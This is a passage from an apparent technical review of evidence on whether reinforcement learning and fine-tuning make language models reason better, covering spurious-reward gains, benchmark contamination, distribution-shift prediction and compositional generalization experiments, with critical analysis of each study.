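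On MATH-500, Wu and colleagues reproduced the odd result that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers clearly raised the Qwen model's score. On RandomCalculation, only the correct reward steadily improved performance, and the trained model's average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers had little effect or produced small, erratic gains, which faded as the calculations went from 5 steps to 10. Performance collapsed when the reward was inverted so that accurate answers received the lowest reward.

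Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than a strong talent for mathematics, which should have helped on the clean problems too. Their experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because they changed the kind of problem, the scoring and the training data at once. A habit like planning a solution in code could help with competition problems but not with long decimal arithmetic. New competition problems make a fairer comparison, and the AIME 2025 result mostly supports their conclusion. Prompt format may also have contributed to the gains, since the same starting model scores only 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template.

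### Later explanations

Contamination doesn't explain how random rewards could help a model retrieve a memorised answer. One proposed explanation is clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from counting once a token's probability has moved too far, typically by a fifth of its starting value. A token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, so the limits are symmetrical. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so having only a lower limit leaves a slight upward push. This makes tokens that were already likely, including those of a memorised answer, even more likely. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also uses clipping in its explanation, though it emphasises habits from pretraining.

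Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If *n* of a group's *G* rollouts are correct, the expected damage is *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. For 16 rollouts, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but also 1.75 when only 2 are. The formula measures only how much useful signal random rewards wipe out, so it may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise. The paper also reports that random rewards raised a Llama model trained on another model's solutions from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500, and presents this as evidence against contamination. But both the Llama model's base and the model that wrote the solutions show contamination on MATH-500, as the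 paper notes, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for retrieval of memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They copied internal activations from the model trained on spurious rewards into the starting model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the starting model then answered correctly. They traced the effect to layers 18 to 20 and found nothing comparable in Llama. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so they counted every real improvement as recall. One of the two tests they treated as contaminated is Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no completions.

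In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that contamination isn't the full explanation. They took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training and ran reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards brought an average gain of 79.5 points and random rewards 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on more task-focused data, random rewards brought an average gain of 26.8 points. This gain was concentrated in four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

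In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Nonsense questions have no answers to recall, so the training must have brought out a general way of responding to such prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which uses a small artificial setting, likewise finds that the effect depends on the prompts. It also finds that random rewards on a broad mix of prompts make a model's abilities collapse.

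The 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Memory of the test problems probably explains a good part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can clearly raise scores without it. Either way, the gain is weak evidence about whether the method taught the model to reason.

### Practising the type of task

In OLMo-2, the large gains from random rewards appeared once the model had trained on task-focused data. Such data can prepare a model for a test even if they include none of the test's problems. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The paper treats it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it distorts comparisons between models.

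They compared 56 pretrained models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and modelled accuracy as

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance, *r* is the score from guessing, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones at equal computation. This advantage was large until every model was fine-tuned on the same task data, about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU.

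| Comparison | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer minus older, after the same task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training minus older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further task training for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show how Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the correction. They gave some models practice, which created an artificial advantage, and then removed it by giving all the models practice. They also found evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice and not from memorized questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead in the usual format but had a large one when the same questions were multiple choice.

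In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend this correction as a default for benchmarks. To apply it to a reasoning method, researchers would fine-tune both the starting model and the improved one on the same practice problems before measuring the gain. If the gain disappears, the method probably supplied little beyond practice. But the correction doesn't remove stored answers, and it may even make the model more likely to produce them. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, fine-tuning on clean data revived the contaminated model's advantage.

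Seeing a test problem is also hard to separate from practising its type, because training data can contain the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for such duplicates. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

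They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half they left out of the fine-tuning. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories did not rise, but Olmo 3 scores near chance on that test, so it might have missed a small gain. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. These results show that such contamination could raise MuSR scores, but the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's own data, so they don't show that it has inflated published ones.

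### New, generated, private and rewritten tests

The simplest remedy is to test a model on problems written after its training data ends, since they can't be in that data. AIME 2025 shows the value of this for Qwen2.5. But the same exam may not work for later models, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include the 2025 problems and their solutions. New problems can also repeat old ideas in other words, and an annual exam provides few new problems.

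A generator can produce any number of new problems of known length and difficulty, but they will all be of a similar kind. RandomCalculation tests long arithmetic and little else, and a model trained on similar generators will do well on it because of that training.

Private tests, whose owners never publish the problems, can stay new to models for longer and cover harder material. But outsiders have to trust the owner's answer key, and developers who test many versions of a model on the same private set can still end up choosing one that scored well by luck.

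Rewriting known problems keeps their difficulty roughly constant, which makes results on the new and original versions easy to compare. Changing the numbers catches a model that only recalls old answers, but the model may still have memorized the solution method. Spiesberger and colleagues count even a reworded problem as a duplicate of the original. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, contamination with GSM8K also gave models trained with GRPO an advantage on GSMPlus (a set of altered GSM8K problems), though a smaller one. They interpret this as a sign of more general learning, and a similar advantage on an unrelated programming test supports that interpretation. But some of the advantage on GSMPlus could come from memorizing the original problems.

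Two well-known tests of this sort, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k, date from 2024. GSM1k consists of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Many models of the time scored lower on the two tests than on the original GSM8K problems, but those models are now several generations old. In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in problems from common tests, but stopped reasoning in code when they retold the problems as a different story.

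Open problems are a stronger safeguard against recall. A model that solves one may use published techniques, but it can't have read the proof. But the proof is evidence about the whole system, which may combine pretraining, several kinds of further training, a great deal of computation and guidance from a mathematician. To credit any one method, researchers would need to run the same system without that method and see whether it still produced the proof.

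## Does a better matched score predict a better score under shift?

For image classifiers, a model's score on a matched test set often predicted how well it would do on shifted problems, which is useful because new tests are expensive to make. The relationship is looser for language models, and it is a poor guide to which of two reasoning methods will do better under shift when both start from the same model.

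### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers. For each kind of shift, they took models trained on the same source of images but differing in design, size, training time or amount of data. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on a matched test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line through the points.

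One source dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One of the shifted sets was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had built by repeating the original procedure. Across 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy. On satellite photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4% across 162 models.

The fit is this good only on stretched axes. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would have to bend near the ends. Miller and colleagues used a scale called the probit. The logit is very similar and easier to calculate:

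logit(*a*) = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

On the logit scale, going from 50% to 60% covers the same distance as going from 90% to about 93%.

Most models did worse on the shifted set than on the matched one, but by a predictable amount. Longer training, more data from the same source or different settings moved a model along the same line relating matched and shifted scores. The slope of that line can exceed one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a slope of 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 points on a newly collected one. A shifted gain that exceeds the matched gain therefore doesn't prove special robustness.

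Under some shifts, matched accuracy predicted shifted accuracy poorly. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Models with 95% matched accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on those images. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit, with an R² (the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for) of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

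Miller and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mathematical setting, that models' matched scores and scores under shift follow a line when the direction of the shift does not depend on the models under test. This relationship can fail when someone chooses the shift to defeat those models. That exception may apply to reasoning tests, because their designers often keep the problems that current models get wrong.

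### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such a line as a baseline. They define the *effective robustness* of a model *f* as

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is matched accuracy, acc₂ is shifted accuracy, and *β*(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with matched accuracy *x*. They fit the line to ordinary models only, so an ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero.

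Suppose, as an invented example, that the line for a group of language models is logit(*β*(*x*)) = logit(*x*) − 0.81, where *x* is the matched score and *β*(*x*) is the predicted shifted score. A starting model scores 60% on the matched test. The logit of 0.60 is 0.405, and 0.405 − 0.81 = −0.405, which is the logit of 0.40. The line therefore predicts 40% on the shifted test, and the model scores exactly that. Two methods each raise its shifted score to 50%.

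| | Matched (%) | Shifted (%) | Shifted gain | Line predicts (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 40 | | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Method A | 70 | 50 | 10 | 50.9 | −0.9 |
| Method B | 62 | 50 | 10 | 42.1 | +7.9 |

Method A's shifted gain is about what one would expect from any ordinary change that raised the matched score to 70%. Method B's gain needs some other explanation. For instance, method B may have taught the model to ignore irrelevant details, which would hardly raise the matched score. Method A is still the better choice, though, because it does equally well on shifted problems and 8 points better on matched ones.

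Effective robustness is thus a clue to where a gain came from, but a method can have high effective robustness and still lower accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues found this with image models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet for one common design, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore say a useful method should both lie above the line and improve accuracy on the shifted test.

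The measure also depends on which models the line is fitted to. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to image models trained on two different collections, and the positions of the lines depend on which collection the matched test comes from. The problem is worse for language models, whose training data differ between developers.

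### What holds for language models

The nearest counterpart to these plots uses losses instead of accuracies. A model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the correct text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on different data sets across more than 6,000 checkpoints, and found that they followed smooth curves of the form

*L*₂ ≈ *K* · (*L*₁ − *E*₁)^*κ* + *E*₂

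*L*₁ and *L*₂ are one model's losses on two data sets, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses it could reach on them, and *K* and *κ* are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved models onto a clearly different curve. Model size and training settings had almost no effect on the curve, and even a very different architecture made little difference.

These results concern pretraining, and a reasoning method that trains a model on new problems changes the training data, the factor that mattered most in them. A smooth curve for losses also doesn't guarantee useful predictions of accuracy. One model's loss followed its curve on ARC-Challenge, a science test, while its accuracy never rose above chance.

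The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from the train-before-test experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who gave every model the same additional training before each test. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked them. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

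| | Models as released | After practice on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Average *τ* over all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| *τ* between GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average *τ* between NQ-Open, a trivia test, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Share of all score variation that one common factor explains | 70% | 86% |

Without ties, a *τ* of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a *τ* of 0.76 means about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set.

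Benchmarks therefore disagree in large part because models have had unequal amounts of training for them. But the models were trained separately for each benchmark, so the experiment didn't test whether what a model learns on one benchmark transfers to another. It shows that models that do well on one task after training for it tend to do well on other tasks after training for those. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the common factor rises with pretraining compute, so much of the agreement probably comes from large models beating far smaller ones.

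Another of their results suggests that further training makes such predictions less reliable. Plain pretrained models ranked in much the same order by how well they predicted ordinary text as they later did on the benchmarks after practice, with an average *τ* of 0.78. The agreement was weaker for models that had already had instruction tuning, with an average *τ* of 0.51.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied real shifts within single training runs. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on small training sets to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many checkpoints, they scored each model on a matched test and seven shifted ones. They used the matched score to predict each shifted score and calculated how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. These differences correlated positively for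 some pairs of shifted tests and negatively for others, and the same pair could change sign from one model to another. If robustness were a single property, the correlations would usually be positive, because a checkpoint that beat the prediction on one shifted test would usually beat it on the others too.

Some of those correlations may be noise. OPT's largest version scored 49.7% on a shifted test called PAWS, where guessing scores 50%, so changes in its PAWS score may mean very little. After training on one collection, the largest OLMo2 model beat the largest OPT model by 1.9 points on the matched test and by 19.9 on PAWS, but lost by 16.1 on SciTail, a shifted test made from science questions. A researcher with only one of these shifted tests would have confidently concluded that one model generalises better, but which model would have depended on the test.

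### Two methods on one model

Matched scores can correlate strongly with shifted scores across models yet tell us almost nothing about which of two methods will score better under shift. Suppose matched and shifted scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points across many models, and shifted scores deviate from the fitted line with a standard deviation of 4 points. The line then explains 96% of the variation in shifted scores. If two methods applied to one model have matched scores 2 points apart, the line predicts a shifted difference of about 2 points. But if their deviations from the line are independent, the difference between those deviations has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. If the deviations are also normally distributed, the method with the better matched score has only about a 64% chance of having the better shifted score.

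The models differ mainly in overall strength, which affects both tests and produces most of the correlation. Two methods applied to the same starting model share its size and pretraining, so other differences matter much more. If the matched scores of a group of methods had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same line, with the same scatter around it, would explain about 35% of the variation in their shifted scores.

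That calculation assumes that methods' scores scatter at random. But a method can raise the matched score and lower the shifted one by strengthening a strategy that works only on the matched problems. For example, training that reinforced the multiply-and-subtract shortcut would raise a model's score on the shopping worksheets and lower it on worksheets with discounts.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs in practice. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks on the tumour images of Camelyon17, for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher matched accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. But when they plotted only the ten-epoch versions of all ten networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. The points formed a vertical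 line, with similar matched scores and widely different shifted ones. Four of five further data sets also showed inverse correlations to some extent. In such cases, the checkpoint with the best matched score is not the best one for shifted data.

Chen and colleagues, whose Oracle Performance Gap came up earlier, report something similar for mathematics problems. They used a language model's numerical representations of 44,785 problems to measure how similar the problems were in meaning, and trained on 2,000 that were close together. They then tested on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. The gains turned into losses as the distance increased. Each problem in a set of 80 is worth 1.25 points, so small losses are weak evidence, but one would expect a matched gain to mislead after training this narrow.

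### The counterfactual test

Chen and colleagues use another shifted test to argue that reinforcement learning teaches models to recite rather than reason. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems so that each states a false rule, which the tested model must follow. One rule puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Another counts a number's divisors by adding values that should be multiplied, so 12 has 5 divisors instead of 6. An answer is correct only if the model applies the stated rule and no other.

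| Model after reinforcement learning on MATH | Ordinary problems (%) | Counterfactual problems (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 64.20 | 36.00 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.80 | 41.20 | 33.6 |

The table, main text and appendix don't give the starting models' scores on the counterfactual problems, so the results can't show how much of the 7B model's 5.2-point gain on MATH carried over. The trained model's fall is 33.6 points whatever the untrained model scored. If the untrained model scored 36% on the counterfactual problems, the whole gain carried over. If it scored 41%, none did, and if it scored 46%, training made the model worse at following unfamiliar rules.

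The starting models' scores on other tests can't replace the missing scores. On the balanced MATH set from Chen and colleagues' difficulty experiment, the starting models scored 69.0% and 79.0%, higher than the trained models scored on the ordinary problems here. The two sets of ordinary problems probably differ, although the paper describes both as balanced. The counterfactual problems come from only some of the ordinary ones, so part of the fall in scores could be due to which problems Gemini rewrote.

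The test does show that both trained models often fail to apply a rule stated in the problem, and in the worked examples they use the usual rule instead. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain a fall of around 30 points. They did not check Gemini's reference answers, and one published example defines speed as time divided by distance but gives the answer in the wrong units, kilometres per hour.

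Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they write that models "consistently ignore the new premise", since the 7B model followed the new rule correctly in 41.2% of cases. It also did better than the 3B model on both kinds of problem, which fits the pattern across models. To find out whether reinforcement learning made either model more rigid, researchers would have to run the versions from before that training on the same counterfactual problems.

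## Do gains reach longer, harder and recombined problems?

A gain usually carries over to problems a little longer or harder than those in training, but it shrinks as the problems get longer or harder still. It carries over less reliably to problems that combine separately learned skills, unless the training included some problems that combine skills. The clearest evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, because researchers know all of the training data and can say exactly what is new about a test problem.

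### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built such a setting, DataAlchemy. In each problem, the model gets a short string of letters and two operations to carry out in order. A rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. If asked to rotate and then shift APPL, the model should write the intermediate string, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN.

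Zhao and colleagues trained models on some ordered pairs of operations and tested them on others. Two operations make four such pairs, since a pair can repeat the same operation. A solution counted as correct only if the intermediate string and the answer both matched exactly. The models scored 100% on pairs from the training data, 0.01% on a new pair of familiar operations, and 0% when the new pair included an operation absent from training. When steps and answers were scored separately, some solutions had correct steps but a wrong answer, while others had wrong steps but a correct answer.

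| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the model carries out the first operation correctly and then finishes as if it were solving a training problem. In one published example, a model trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted that string to HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP.

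The last two rows arise because a rotation and a shift give the same answer in either order. Shifting APPL gives PPLA, and rotating PPLA gives CCYN, the same answer as before. The model trained on the opposite order writes the wrong intermediate step, NCCY, but still ends at CCYN. Scoring only the answers would therefore have shown perfect transfer.

Even the 0.01% is probably coincidence. For a string such as ANAN, rotating and shifting both give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues also tried a third operation, reversal, whose order relative to the shift does matter. A model trained on one order got no steps or answers right on the other. When a model was trained on three of the four pairs of shift and reversal, its accuracy on the fourth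 was 6.7% or 9.2%, depending on which pair was left out.

The models also failed to generalize to new lengths. After training only on four-letter strings, they solved no problems with three or five letters. In one example, a model answered a five-letter problem with four letters.

### How much could that training teach?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the training did little to make the models learn how to combine operations. In the hardest tests, a model trained only to rotate strings has to shift them. Its training data doesn't define a shift, so no learner could solve the problem. Rotating a string twice also returns the original, so a model trained only on double rotations can get every answer right by copying the input.

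The tests on new pairs are fairer, but three training pairs are very few. A model can score 100% on those three by treating each pair as a single operation, which wouldn't help it with a new pair. Training that rewarded learning the operations separately would need many more pairs. Thirty operations would make 900, and researchers could hold back some of those for the test.

Another of the paper's results suggests that the models had learned something reusable. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data that included the new pair, about 1.5 examples of it in every 10,000 were enough for accuracy to rise quickly. They describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But if the data contained each of the 456,976 four-letter strings once, that share would be about 70 examples. Memorising 70 answers would not give the models the rest, so they must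 have learned a rule for the new pair, probably built from operations they already knew.

Results on the same tests look worse at first for two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. Both gave random answers before fine-tuning and scored 100% on the training pairs afterwards. On new pairs, Llama scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, so little of the roughly 100-point gain on the training pairs carried over. After training on two-step problems, Llama solved no one-step or three-step problems, and Qwen solved only 0.26% of the three-step problems.

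However, the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of one narrow template that used codes instead of the operations' names. This probably replaced the models' earlier, more flexible habits. The result is a useful warning about heavy fine-tuning on a few patterns, but weak evidence about what the same models can do when someone describes the operations in plain words.

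### A bound that grows with the shift

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their view. It limits a model's average loss on test problems, *R*(test):

*R*(test) ≤ *R̂*(train) + 2*B*Δ + *B* · √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Here *R̂*(train) is the average loss on *n* training examples, *B* is the largest possible loss, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The shift Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no problems in common.

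The right-hand side grows with the shift, but it is only an upper bound. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that *B* is 1, and the other two terms are negligible. With a Δ of 0.3, the theorem allows any error rate from 0 to 60%. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound is at least 100% and excludes no error rate. For a loss between 0 and *B*, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, but dropping it only raises the Δ at which the bound becomes uninformative from 0.5 to 1.

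The total variation Δ is 1 whenever no test problem can occur in the training data, as in the tests on new pairs. This also holds for the shopping worksheets from the first section when every quantity and price is larger than any in training, yet the multiply-and-subtract procedure still gets every answer right. The theorem therefore can't show whether a shift ruins a method or has no effect on it.

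The bound can also fail without any shift, because its last term is valid only for a model chosen before anyone looked at the training data, and training selects a model because it fits those data. For example, a lookup table that stores the solutions to its 10,000 training strings and answers everything else wrongly has zero training loss. With no shift and a *δ* of 0.05, the formula caps the table's error rate at about 1.2%, but it would fail on about 98% of new four-letter strings. Standard bounds prevent this by adding a term that grows with the variety of models the training could have produced.

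### When every step is familiar

Another theorem treats a new combination of steps quite differently. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has learned single steps and must now carry out a chain of *T* steps that it has never seen as a whole. They prove that

*R*(chain) ≤ (*Bk* / ln 2) · (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_T)

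*R*(chain) is the average loss on the final answer, and *R*ᵢ is the average loss on step *i* when everything before it is correct. Each step is *k* tokens long, and *B* is the largest possible loss on one token.

The proof bounds how often the first mistake falls at each step. If a chain goes wrong, the model began the first failed step from a correct position. A model that always writes its most probable token can go wrong only where the right token has a probability of at most one half. That token then has a loss of at least ln 2, or at least (ln 2)/*k* averaged over the step. The first mistake can therefore fall at step *i* in at most a share *R*ᵢ*k*/ln 2 of cases. Adding up the steps and counting each failure as the maximum loss *B* gives the theorem. By the same reasoning, if each step fails at most 1% of the time from a correct starting point, a nine-step chain fails at most 9% of the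 time.

The formula penalizes errors in a chain's steps but not the chain's novelty. When Liang and colleagues estimate those errors from training data, they add a term that grows with the variety of possible models, a kind of term the earlier bound lacks. Even without that term, the formula is too loose to predict real scores. With 20 tokens per step, its upper limit on the loss is below the maximum loss only if the step losses add up to less than 0.035, an average of less than 0.004 over nine steps.

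Liang and colleagues extend the theorem to steps that differ from those in training. If *Q*ᵢ is the distribution of training examples for step *i* and *D*ᵢ is the distribution that the model meets in the new chain, each step adds a term to the sum in brackets:

disc(*D*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ) = the largest value of |*R*(*D*ᵢ) − *R*(*Q*ᵢ)| for any predictor the model could have become

This term can stay small even when two distributions share no examples, as long as every available predictor does about equally well on both. But a large neural network could become a predictor that is right on one and wrong on the other wherever it can tell them apart, so for language models the term may often be close to its maximum. In that case the extended theorem, like the bound from Zhao and colleagues, is consistent with failure but doesn't imply it.

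DataAlchemy's results are compatible with the theorem because a step is familiar only if the model's entire input at that point resembles its training text. When a model has to rotate APPL a second time, its input still includes the instruction to rotate twice, which never appeared in its training data.

### Chains of up to nine operations

Liang and colleagues tested their account on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a chain of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on data containing about 5,000 steps in total, arranged as single steps, as three-step chains, or as a mixture of three-step and five-step chains. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

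| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with chain of thought | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains, with chain of thought | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Mixture, with chain of thought | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Mixture, answer only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

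With written steps, most of the ability learned on three-step chains carried over to nine-step chains, but without them almost none did. Still, accuracy fell faster than it would have if every step had been equally familiar. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step chains should solve about 98% of nine-step chains (0.993³), but it solved 79.3%. The same calculation gives 77% for the model trained on single steps, which solved 22.3%. Steps in a long chain must therefore be harder for the model than steps in a short one, perhaps because the text lists more remaining operations than the model saw in training.

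To test recombination, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the multi-step training chains, so it appeared in training only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step chains was then between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on which operation was left out. If the test chains are random, about 13% don't contain that operation, so most of the chains the model solved must include it.

The format of the steps mattered too. In the usual format, each step repeats the current string and lists the remaining operations. When the model left these out of its steps, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains, but by only 1.3 points on three-step chains.

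A larger model of the same family scored only 0.01% on new pairs in DataAlchemy, which suggests that much of the difference from these results comes from the training data. Atom-Task has more operations and far more varied chains, it shows each operation individually, and its fine-tuning is hundreds of times shorter. A pretrained model may also already know how to reverse a string. The main tables don't include Qwen3-4B's scores before fine-tuning, so they show how well the trained model handles long chains but not how much fine-tuning improved it.

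### New maps and longer routes

The two kinds of shift can also have opposite results in one experiment. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. They trained the models first on random walks over all the maps, which showed which points were neighbours, and then on shortest paths from one map only. The models had to answer directly with a sequence of compass directions.

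The models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps not used in the shortest-path training, provided the route was no longer than those in training. Their success fell sharply on longer routes, even on the map used in training. This might be only because longer routes give the models more chances to make a mistake, so Tong and colleagues also split each long route into two halves of lengths seen in training and tested the models on each half.

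| Length of route (steps) | Whole route right (%) | Both halves right separately (%) | Whole route right when both halves are (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 | 77.4 | 84.6 | 81.1 |
| 31 to 40 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 58.9 |

Between the two groups, the rate of solving both halves fell by 5 points. Among problems where both halves were solved, the rate of solving the whole route fell by 22 points. Tong and colleagues conclude that the models can't apply a learned rule stably over many steps. The numbers fit that conclusion, but cutting the route in half also gives the model a point on a shortest path, which the full problem doesn't. Some of the 22-point fall may therefore reflect the difficulty of planning a longer route.

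The answer format is another possible cause. The models write only directions, with no chain of thought, so their current position never appears in the text. In Atom-Task, accuracy on long chains was lower when the model left out the steps, and also when it wrote the steps but left out the current state. It is not known whether models in this setting would manage longer routes if they wrote down each position.

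A little extra data helped greatly, as it had in DataAlchemy. Making routes of 32 and 34 steps about 1% of the training data raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps did little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 steps made the model worse. But adding 32- and 34-step routes extends the training range past 30 steps, so the gain doesn't show that the model can generalise to routes longer than those it trained on.

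Tong and colleagues took models at various stages of supervised training and used reinforcement learning to reward them for writing valid shortest paths. The resulting models never beat the best supervised model on new maps or longer routes. A likely reason is that a program can compute the best route directly, so supervised training already had perfect solutions to copy. Reinforcement learning did stay stable for about 20 epochs, whereas supervised training eventually overfitted and lost accuracy on long routes.

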